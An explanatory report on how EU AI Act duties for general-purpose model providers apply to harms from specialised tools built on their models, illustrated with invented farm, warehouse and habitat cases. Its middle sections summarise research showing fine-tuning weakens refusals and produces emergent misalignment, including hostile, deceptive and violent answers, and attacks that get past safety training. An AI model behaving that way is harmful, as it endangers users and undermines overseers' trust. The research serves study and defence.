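# Do duties on AI model providers reach harms caused by specialised tools built on their models?

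## What is a model-level obligation, and who stands between the model and the harm?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The usual example is a large language model, which learns to read and write from huge amounts of text. Farmers, warehouse managers and ecologists often use such a model through a specialised tool that another company has built around it. That company may first have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller, usually specialised dataset.

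If the tool then gives bad advice, or steers a machine into someone, the company that trained the model is only indirectly connected to the harm and may not know the tool exists. Whether it owes anything to the people harmed depends largely on what triggers each legal duty. The trigger can be the release of a model, the sale of a tool for a certain job, the sale of a dangerous product, or the damage itself.

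The main law is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since 1 August 2024. It has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for AI systems, so a company first has to know which it has made.

### Models and systems

An AI system is the working product, and a model is a component of it. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission reproduces this definition in its published answers to companies. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, which is the example in recital 97 of the Act (a recital is an explanatory paragraph before a law's articles).

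A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and the design for combining them, and it turns one string of text into another. An AI system adds other components to the model, such as a screen where a farmer can type a question, a feed of local weather, a database of product labels and a filter that blocks certain answers. The same model can be part of thousands of systems at once.

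Some large models are not general-purpose ones. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's actual breadth of ability takes precedence over the number. The Commission's examples of models outside the definition include one that can only transcribe speech and one that can only model weather, though each was trained with ten times that much computation. By the same reasoning, a model trained from scratch to forecast frost in orchards would fall outside the model rules however large it was. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines.

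The line between model and system is less clear than recital 97 suggests. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and examined more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, and many texts explained a model only by its place in a system. They propose defining a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model because it changes the parameters, while redesigning the interface changes only the system.

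Courts and regulators have already dealt with faults both in models and in the applications built on them. In a Chinese case discussed by Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the developers of the chat app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because components they had built around the model had drawn out the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train its underlying model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have stayed in the model, where a remedy aimed at the service could not remove it.

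### From the model provider to the person harmed

The chain starts with the model provider, the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges money. The European Commission says placing a model on the market includes first uploading it to a public repository and first giving access to it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to a model on another company's servers. A company outside the EU can also be a model provider if its model reaches the EU market.

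The next party is the tool builder, which makes a tool for one sector by adapting or embedding someone else's model. The Act has no role by that name, so a tool builder's legal position depends on what it does. If it changes the model, for example by fine-tuning, it is a downstream modifier. If it places an AI system on the market or puts one into service under its own name, it is a system provider. A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result as an app is both, while a firm that connects its software to an unchanged model through an API is only a system provider.

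Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, addresses the same subject with four actors: foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Teichmann would assign duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Companies that train models would owe duties of transparency and safety, while companies that adapt or use them would manage the risks of the particular setting. This principle seems right, but it is harder to apply when a fault in the model shows up in only one setting, because the company that controls the cause is then not the one that could have foreseen the harm.

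The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a farm or a warehouse operator. Someone who uses a system for private, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. The harm falls on someone or something beyond the deployer, perhaps an employee, a neighbour or a river. An injured person may have no contract with any company in the chain.

The Act has rules for providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. The European Commission points out that for general-purpose models, it regulates only the provider. An employer that buys licences for its staff to use a model already on the EU market therefore has no obligation to check that the model complies.

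One company can hold several roles. A developer that puts its own model into its own app is both the model provider and the system provider, and owes both sets of duties. A farm cooperative that fine-tunes a downloaded model and uses the resulting tool on its own fields is the modifier, the system provider and the deployer.

A tool builder can become a model provider without having trained anything. Suppose an American company supplies a model to a tool builder outside the EU, and the tool builder then sells its tool inside the EU. The American company normally counts as the model provider from that moment. But if the American company has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU, the European Commission treats the tool builder as the provider.

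### What makes an obligation model-level

A model-level obligation is a duty that a company takes on by making a model available, whatever anyone later uses the model for. The provider owes it from the first day of supply, even if nobody ever builds a crop app or warehouse tool on the model. In the EU, providers mainly have to document the model, with further duties for the most advanced models.

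The trigger, placing a model on the market, is broad. In the European Commission's reading, a company can do this without giving the model to anyone else, by using it for internal processes that are essential to a service it sells to others. The trigger also doesn't depend on the sector where the model is used, so it applies equally whether the model ends up in a poetry app or a forklift controller.

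Other duties depend on how an AI system is used. In the EU, software that ranks job applicants can carry heavy requirements, while very similar software that ranks seed varieties may carry none. According to the European Commission's published answers, it was estimated when the Commission was preparing its proposal for the Act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. That estimate predates most tools built on language models, so it is at best a rough guide to the situation now.

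Under product law, a forklift has to meet machinery safety rules because it is a machine, whether or not it contains AI. Liability law applies when somebody has suffered damage and wants compensation. A company's label under the AI Act does not settle whether it owes that compensation, and the European Commission expressly limits its guidelines to the Act, excluding other EU law, "including on liability".

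A model-level duty is attractive because it binds the model provider even when the provider knows nothing about the specialised tools built on its model. This also limits what the duty can contain, because the same rule has to cover every possible use. Lawmakers can require a provider to describe its model's abilities and limits, but they can hardly require it to check a tool's herbicide doses. A tool can therefore badly hurt someone even when the model provider has met all its model-level obligations.

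### The AI Act's two tracks and their dates

The Act combines two of these approaches, one for general-purpose models and one for high-risk systems. The model rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, with additional duties where a model carries systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The high-risk rules apply to AI systems with certain listed uses or with a safety role in a regulated product, and they place most requirements on the system provider and some on the deployer. The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, but the AI Office takes over, with some exceptions, where the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

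The two tracks also take effect at different times. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The high-risk requirements do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved both dates back because technical standards and national authorities were late.

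| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office enforcement of the model duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
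| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of a listed use |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of a regulated product; for machinery, matching requirements under machinery law by the same date |

High-risk systems placed on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from the requirements unless the system provider significantly changes their design afterwards. According to the recitals, once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are exempt too, as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Software changes more often than most machines do, so how long a tool stays exempt will probably depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

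### Three hypothetical cases

The following cases are invented. They differ in how the tool builder obtained the model, whether it changed the model, and what the damage is.

The first is a crop adviser. A software firm downloads an open-weight language model, one whose trained parameters are public, fine-tunes it on agronomy data, and sells the result to farmers as an app. The company that released the model may never have heard of the firm. A farmer asks the app how much herbicide to spray, and it recommends the wrong dose. The farmer follows the advice, the crop dies, and herbicide washes off the field and pollutes a stream.

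The second is a warehouse system. A logistics software firm pays for API access to a commercial model. The model stays on its provider's servers, and the firm does not fine-tune it. The firm writes software around the model that assigns work to warehouse staff and directs autonomous forklifts. A warehouse operator buys and runs the system. During a shift, one of the forklifts injures a worker.

The third is a habitat survey tool. A planning application to build on certain land has to show whether protected species live there. An ecological consultancy fine-tunes an image-and-text model to find such species in survey photographs, and uses the tool in its own work for clients. On one site the tool misses a protected species. The planning authority approves the application based on the survey, and construction destroys the habitat, though no person is hurt.

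## How do harms arise when a general model is specialised?

When the crop adviser recommends the wrong herbicide dose, the mistake may have started in any of several places. The downloaded model may never have contained the right dose. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model answers. The app may have looked up the label of a different product, or the farmer may have asked about a crop that the software firm never tested. Which company could have caught the mistake before it reached the farmer depends on where it started.

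### Four sources of harm

A defect in the base model exists before anyone builds a tool on it. The model provider knows how it trained the model and can look for general weaknesses, such as a tendency to invent figures. But it has little reason to test herbicide doses among the thousands of subjects people might ask about. The software firm does have a reason, and it could find the gap by asking the model a few hundred questions about herbicide labels before building on it.

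Fine-tuning can add a fault that the base model did not have. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that such a fault exists only in the fine-tuned version, so the developer who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair it. The firm behind the crop adviser has both versions and can give them the same test, but it may not know what to test for. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that model providers are unlikely to predict the risks of every possible modification, and that the companies that modify a model may lack the access or information to find the risks they have added.

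The fault can also lie in the system around the model. Many tools use retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Others have sensors, standing instructions (prompts) or connections that let the model's output trigger an action. In the warehouse, a sensor that misses a pallet could lead the system to send a forklift down a blocked aisle, even if the model's answer was sensible given its input. The logistics firm chose these parts and can test them together, and the warehouse operator may notice a dirty sensor. The model provider sees at most the requests that reach its servers.

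A tool can also pass all its tests and then fail in conditions that nobody tested, such as winter light, a regional dialect or a new pest. Spotting the mismatch often takes both the tool builder, who knows what was tested, and the deployer, who knows where the tool is used. The ecological consultancy is better placed than most because it both built the survey tool and uses it.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

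Model providers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning two chat models on harmless, everyday questions and answers made them comply with harmful requests more often.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a similar experiment but paid more attention to chance. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They repeated the training five times for each combination of model and collection, changing only the random seed, and then gave every version 440 unsafe instructions, ranging from requests for insults to requests for unqualified medical or legal advice. Compliance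 rose substantially in every combination, but by varying amounts. Two versions of Llama trained on the same data for the same length of time complied with 73% and 82% of the unsafe instructions.

The content of the data seems to matter more than the act of training. When Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, they measured far less compliance with bad requests than after training on answers written by people. They also found that compliance does not always produce harmful text. When a user wanted insults for a relative, one model produced a bland remark about the economy, which the scoring software counted as compliance.

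GPT-4o mini, a commercial model that customers fine-tune through OpenAI's interface, became less likely to comply with unsafe requests after the same kind of training. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the process, and the training log showed a safety check. A provider that hosts the fine-tuning can add such safeguards, but the company that released the crop adviser's model for download cannot, because the software firm trains the model on its own machines.

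General question-and-answer data differs from specialist data, and the closest results for a specialised sector come from medicine. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built on. Safety scores dropped from 5.60 for the base model to 4.50 for the medical model at 8 billion parameters, and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found more mixed results. One medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its base, while three others were less safe.

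The effects of specialisation can also be small. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion parameters on 9,502 healthcare examples or 15,000 legal or financial ones, then made 200 harmful requests. In the models that already had safety training, compliance rose by 3.3 percentage points on average and by 10.3 points in the worst case. An earlier round of scoring had shown a collapse in refusals in one model, but only because the scoring software did not recognise refusals containing a curly apostrophe and counted many of them as compliance. Other studies that count refusals by keyword could contain the same error.

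Paramkusham also measured truthfulness, which probably matters more to a farmer than refusals do. Gemma-2 2B lost 5.6 to 6.9 points on a test of common misconceptions after healthcare or financial training, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal or financial training. The same kind of training can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe while improving its performance on the intended task, so a tool builder that tests only that task may miss the problem. In one experiment in *Lost in Refusal* (2026), fine-tuning a model to summarise articles improved the summaries by about 8 points on a standard measure of overlap with reference texts. The measured drift towards unsafe answers in Korean also rose by 4.5 points.

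*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 100 harmless examples could badly weaken a model's refusals while only mildly reducing its general ability. A few safety examples could restore the refusals, though such remedies do not work everywhere. Training on 100 examples takes far less than a third of the original model's training compute, the threshold at which the European Commission's guidelines start to treat the modifier as a model provider.

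*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair that adds the base model's internal pattern for refusal back into the fine-tuned version. On a medical version of Llama 2, a preliminary form of the repair cut the success rate of one automated attack from 31% to 4%. Even without the repair, the medical model refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, so its weakness showed only under deliberate attack. This kind of weakness is a smaller worry for the crop adviser than a loss of accuracy, because a farmer asking about herbicide is not attacking the model.

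The remedies Paramkusham tested worked less well. Mixing safety text into the training data was meant to reduce compliance with harmful requests, but raised it by 9.6 points on average. Two other methods made little difference. The mixture used preferred replies from general conversations, which may teach something different from the safety examples that Guo and colleagues used. A tool builder therefore has to test its own model before and after applying a published remedy. Most of these experiments used small or older models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest commercial models of late 2026.

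### Changes outside the trained task

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how common the effect is. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 code examples, training one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code. Each version then completed 240 neutrally worded sentence openings. One opening was about betrayal by someone trusted. The control version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

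Such a clear change was rare. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misbehaviour appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. Stopping training earlier avoided it in all seven affected runs, and in five of them the model had learned at least 90% of the task by that point.

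Other researchers are more sceptical of the effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Models had seemed to recover after a little corrective training, but most of that recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open models, by Dickson, which found misalignment rates well under 1%.

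Insecure code is flawed data, whereas a firm that fine-tunes a crop adviser means to use good data, but it may not succeed. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers have produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice in many fields, and even with examples that each look innocent. A farm dataset full of bad advice might therefore cause broader misalignment as well as teach the model wrong doses, but this is conjecture. If it did happen, the firm's own tests would be unlikely to reveal it, because nobody tests a crop app with questions about unrelated topics such as betrayal.

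### Measured errors in farm advice

In *KrishokChat*, Reza, Nimi and Shahid (2026) measured wrong doses directly. They built a large set of Bengali farming questions from 284 official publications in Bangladesh. They then put 346 questions about treating crops to five general models and to KrishokChat-4B, a small model they had fine-tuned on their farm data. Each model answered once without the correct source passage in its input and once with it.

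An answer was correct only if the chemical, the dose and the unit all matched the source. It was unsupported if it contained a chemical or dose that was not in the source. The remaining answers left out something in the source.

| Model | Correct, from memory | Unsupported, from memory | Correct, with source | Unsupported, with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 43.6% | 15.9% | 51.7% | 4.9% |
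| Gemma-4-26B | 38.7% | 9.8% | 54.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.9% | 9.5% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13.3% | 2.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 1.7% | 30.6% | 5.5% |
| KrishokChat-4B (fine-tuned) | 35.6% | 9.0% | 35.0% | 6.1% |

In one example, the source recommended treating rice blast, a fungal disease, with 2 grams of the fungicide mancozeb per litre of water. The model recommended 5 grams per litre of carbendazim, a different chemical. The Qwen and LLaMA models had low rates of unsupported answers from memory mainly because they often recommended no treatment at all.

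Even when the models had the source passage, 4% to 7% of their answers contained an unsupported chemical or dose. Missing knowledge cannot explain those errors, because the right answer was in the input. A working app also has to find the right passage first, so its error rate could be higher. Newer models may do better, as none of the six models tested is among the strongest of late 2026.

Reza and colleagues tested the models on 350 of the questions they had collected from farmers, who tend to write briefly and leave out details. The fine-tuned model, KrishokChat-4B, gave unsupported numbers in 41.1% of its answers, compared with 19.8% on the general farming questions in the main test. The software firm could have found a gap like this only by collecting questions from farmers as well as writing its own.

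The fine-tuned model also hardly ever declined to answer. In another 323 cases, the right response was to refuse or to ask for a missing detail, such as which crop had yellow leaves. KrishokChat-4B did so once (0.3%). The five general models also did poorly, doing so in between 2.8% and 23.8% of cases. Reza and colleagues think fine-tuning taught the model always to answer, because every training example came with an answer. That seems plausible, but their comparison leaves out the model before fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the problem fine-tuning caused.

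Fine-tuning can also improve farm advice. Digital Green, whose Farmer.Chat service has handled more than 1.5 million queries in four countries, tested this with questions from the Indian state of Bihar. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that after fine-tuning on about 12,000 examples checked by people, GPT-4o mini gave 50.3% of the facts that experts considered necessary, up from 26.2%. However, the share of its statements that matched the experts' facts fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Unmatched statements can still be true, but the fine-tuned model made more unverified statements.

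Singh and colleagues accept this trade because they consider a missing precaution more dangerous than a slightly imprecise recommendation. That is reasonable for general growing advice but less convincing for herbicides, where one wrong figure can kill the crop. Their test on 200 pesticide questions is somewhat reassuring, since the fine-tuned system contradicted the experts in 1.4% of cases, compared with 3.2% for the untuned models. But the difference is only a few answers, and the fine-tuned system also had a second model that rewrote the advice and added safety precautions, so the improvement may not come from fine-tuning.

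Data quality mattered a great deal. When Digital Green used 62,000 examples from mixed sources, the model gave 23.6% of the necessary facts, a smaller share than before any fine-tuning. Anyone with a test set could have noticed this before release, and in practice the tool builder is the one who would have it.

Agronomists judged such advice more favourably in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), where they gave several models very high ratings. This is compatible with the Bengali results, because an answer can be sensible overall and still contain a wrong dose. Reviewers in *Towards Large Reasoning Models for Agriculture* (2025) found recurring errors, including badly timed treatments and outdated or banned chemicals.

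### Photographs from outside the test set

A crop-disease tool can score well in testing and still do badly on photographs from other sources. In *AgriSense* (2026), an image classifier named the right disease in 99.3% of 9,828 test photographs from the same collection as its training photographs. It was right on only 27.2% of 238 photographs from elsewhere. The outside sample is small, but the 72-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

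*AgriPath* (2026) tested classifiers on photographs taken in laboratories and in fields, scoring them from 0 to 100 with penalties for missed cases and false alarms. Classifiers trained only on laboratory images scored above 96 in the laboratory and below 7 in the field. Those trained on both kinds scored about 70 to 75 in the field. A tool builder can therefore avoid most of this drop if it knows what its customers' photographs will look like.

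These were dedicated image classifiers, but general-purpose models also make many mistakes on this task. In *MACE*, Roy, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent commercial model, on diseases of ten crops. It was right in 42.8% of cases when it could consult written descriptions of typical symptoms, and in 62.2% when it could also consult descriptions of earlier cases with known diagnoses. On image collections from other sources, the gain was smaller, from 50.7% to 57.0%. The model itself did not change, so the choice of reference material in the surrounding system decided whether many of the diagnoses were right.

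The habitat survey tool could also fail on photographs unlike those in its training data. The crop figures do not show how often it would, and overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a survey. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show the protected species. A tool that never reports the species would be right about the other 990, so it would be 99% accurate but useless. The consultancy would need to know how often the tool misses the species in similar habitat at the same time of year. It could find out by having an ecologist check a sample of photographs, including some in which the tool found nothing.

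### What is missing from the evidence

The farm studies by Reza and colleagues and Singh and colleagues measured errors in written test answers. Neither study traced damage, such as a dead crop or a polluted stream, to those errors. Some wrong doses would do no harm, because the farmer would notice the mistake or check the label.

The evidence is thinner still for the forklift injury and the missed species, neither of which has a documented incident or a measured error rate. Error rates for text are a poor guide to forklift accidents, since a bad instruction injures someone only if the forklift's own brakes and sensors also fail to prevent it. A useful accident rate would require data on hours of operation and near misses. In transport planning, a model's mistake would more often waste time and fuel than hurt anyone, though a route that sent a heavy lorry over a weak bridge could be dangerous.

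Incident records would probably miss many cases even if everyone reported honestly. A farmer may blame the weather for a crop that failed because of a tool's bad advice. An accident report may list the forklift's manufacturer but not the version of the language model that assigned the route. Species missed by a survey tool are the hardest cases to count, because if the survey was the only search, nobody knows that the animal was there. A lack of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that specialised tools are safe.

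### Errors that pass between linked systems

Sometimes every part works as intended and the combination still fails. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives an invented but realistic example of a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates, before surgery, how likely a patient is to die or suffer major complications.
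- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter alarm limits for patients with a high rating from A.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's predictions.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients. Its estimates become more accurate for elderly people, and the update follows a plan the vendor declared in advance, so it probably needs no new approval. But B and C went through their own checks with the old scores. Suppose C applies its tight limits to every patient with a risk above 20%, and the update moves one patient from 22% to 18%. The new estimate may well be better, but C now uses looser limits for that patient and may raise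 the alarm later, even though nobody has changed C. If C's predictions get worse, D may also free a bed too early.

It is hard to say who should have noticed the problem. A's vendor knew about the update and C's vendor knew about C's 20% limit, but perhaps neither knew about both. The hospital knew it had connected A and C but may not have had the technical details of either. Testing the whole chain on old patient records could have revealed the problem, but none of the three had an obvious reason to do so.

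The warehouse system could fail in the same way. Schnurr also describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Suppose the model provider makes a similar replacement behind the API that the logistics firm uses. The old model described an aisle with people in it as "occupied", and the firm's software stops forklifts when it finds that word. The new model is better in most respects, but it writes "in use" instead, so the forklift doesn't stop. The firm could catch this by repeating its tests whenever the model changes, but only if it knows about the change. A firm that only pays for access will learn of it either from the provider or by noticing that a forklift is behaving unexpectedly.

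## What must a model provider do in the EU, and for which harms?

In the warehouse example, the logistics firm knows only what the provider discloses about the model and what the firm's own tests reveal. Two articles of the AI Act set out most of the provider's duties. Article 53 covers every general-purpose model and mainly requires documentation. Article 55 adds duties to assess and reduce risk, but only for the most advanced models and only where the possible damage is very large.

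### Documents for the authorities

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, contains four main duties. A model provider has to:

- write technical documentation for the authorities and keep it up to date;
- inform companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

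The technical documentation describes how the provider trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation. The European Commission also mentions the model's architecture, data, computing power and energy consumption. The provider gives the documentation to the AI Office on request, but Article 53 doesn't give a farmer whose crop has died any right to see it.

Suppose an official wants to know whether the provider had ever noticed wrong herbicide doses. The documentation would show what the provider tested, but it may contain nothing about herbicides, because Article 53 does not specify which subjects to test.

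Energy consumption is the only environmental item in the Commission's description, and it is irrelevant to a polluted stream. Even on energy, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wants more. In October she closed an inquiry into the subject by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

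### What a tool builder learns about the model

The second duty matters more for the three cases because it is the only one that requires the model provider to give information to the tool builder. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum this information must include. The right-hand column below adds examples of what a tool builder could learn from each item.

| Item in Annex XII | What a tool builder could learn |
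|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of AI system the model can go into | Whether the provider had farm advice or machine control in mind |
| Acceptable use policy | Whether the provider forbids some uses, such as safety equipment |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is |
| Interaction with outside hardware and software | How to connect the model to forklift software |
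| Versions of related software | What to install |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Roughly how much computing power the model needs |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether the model accepts photographs, and how many pages of product labels fit into one request |
| Licence | Whether the firm may fine-tune the model and sell the result |
| Technical means needed for integration | Which instructions, tools and infrastructure to use |
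| Type, origin and selection of the data for training, testing and validation | Whether the provider is likely to have used farming texts |

The list does not include performance in any sector or on any task. A company that builds a crop-disease tool learns that the model accepts photographs, but not how often it mistakes one disease for another. Roy and colleagues had to run their own tests to find that out.

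The documentation for the authorities includes evaluation results, but Annex XII does not require providers to give these results to companies building products on the model. A provider can therefore tell the AI Office more about its model's weaknesses than it tells those companies.

Annex XII sets only a minimum. Article 53 also requires that the information give tool builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If a provider knows that its model often confuses units of measurement, there is a fairly strong argument that it must tell tool builders. The argument is much weaker for a fault the provider never looked for, because this duty is about passing on information and does not mention new tests for each sector.

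The provider also has to keep the documents up to date for as long as the model is in use. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats later versions by the same provider as the same model, so a new version can require changes to the existing documents but not a new set. This duty would not have helped the logistics firm whose forklift failed to stop. When the model began to write "in use" instead of "occupied", its output was still text of the same format and maximum size, and every entry required by Annex XII could have stayed the same.

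### Copyright and training data

The last two duties in Article 53 mainly protect authors, publishers and other rights holders. The copyright policy must explain how the provider identifies and respects reservations of rights, by which rights holders refuse to let others mine their works for data. The provider must use the Commission's template for the public summary, published on 24 July 2025 according to the law firm Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*.

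A software firm might learn from the summary, for example, that the provider used hardly any text in the language of the firm's customers. The firm would then have reason to test the model more carefully in that language, but the summary can't replace testing, because a model trained on the right herbicide label may still give the wrong dose.

### Exemptions for open-source models

The firm behind the crop adviser downloaded its model for free, and this may reduce what the model provider owes it. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or the information for tool builders. Unlike other foreign providers, those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative inside it. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

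To qualify as open source, a model must have a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute it; publishing its parameters is not enough. A research-only licence would fail, as would one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The European Commission does allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

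The provider must not charge for the model either, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A provider counts as charging if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. Optional paid support is acceptable as long as the model works without it.

Under the exemption, the software firm mainly loses the description of the training data and the provider's duty to keep the information for tool builders up to date. To qualify, a provider must still publish information on how to use the model, including its capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. The firm can also test the model on its own machines as often as it likes.

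The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their providers must meet every duty in Articles 53 and 55, even though they cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

### Why a weather model falls outside

A company could train a weather model with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, and have none of these duties, because the model does not generate language or turn text into images or video.

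The European Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. The weather model's narrow range of tasks confirms the result. The guidelines apply the same reasoning to models of other physical systems.

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a pure weather model would stay outside it even if it were trained with 10^26 FLOP.

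The model rules therefore depend on how broad a model is, which is a poor measure of the damage it can do. Thousands of farms might rely on one frost forecast, and a single error could destroy more crops than years of bad answers from a chatbot. The forecasting company could still face rules for AI systems, or a claim for damages. The habitat survey tool, by contrast, is built on an image-and-text model, which probably counts as general-purpose if it can write text about a wide range of pictures. A classifier that can only name species would not count.

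### Additional duties for the most advanced models

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

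The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page adds four duties to those in Article 53:

- Evaluation: the provider tests the model by up-to-date methods, which include deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
- Risk assessment and mitigation: the provider looks for systemic risks at EU level and reduces them.
- Incident reporting: the provider records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay".
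- Cybersecurity: the provider protects the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The risk assessment must cover the model's use as well as its development and release. It can therefore include a danger that first appears in another company's farm app, as long as the danger counts as systemic.

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter on safety and security is the most detailed account of what Article 55 means in practice. Following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A provider that does not sign it must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

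### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which comes down to four conditions.

The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A wrong herbicide dose does not fit this requirement well, because in the tests by Reza and colleagues, a model with 4 billion parameters gave unsupported chemicals and doses, and so did much larger models. The threshold also rises over time as the most advanced models improve.

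The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, so a single dead crop, injured worker or lost habitat is far too small to qualify.

The impact must come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The environment is not on this list. A polluted stream might count as harm to public health because people drink from it. To include the loss of a habitat, one would have to argue that it harms society as a whole.

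Finally, the harm must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on the model. A defect in the base model can pass into every tool built on it, but a defect that the ecological consultancy caused by fine-tuning stays in the consultancy's own tool.

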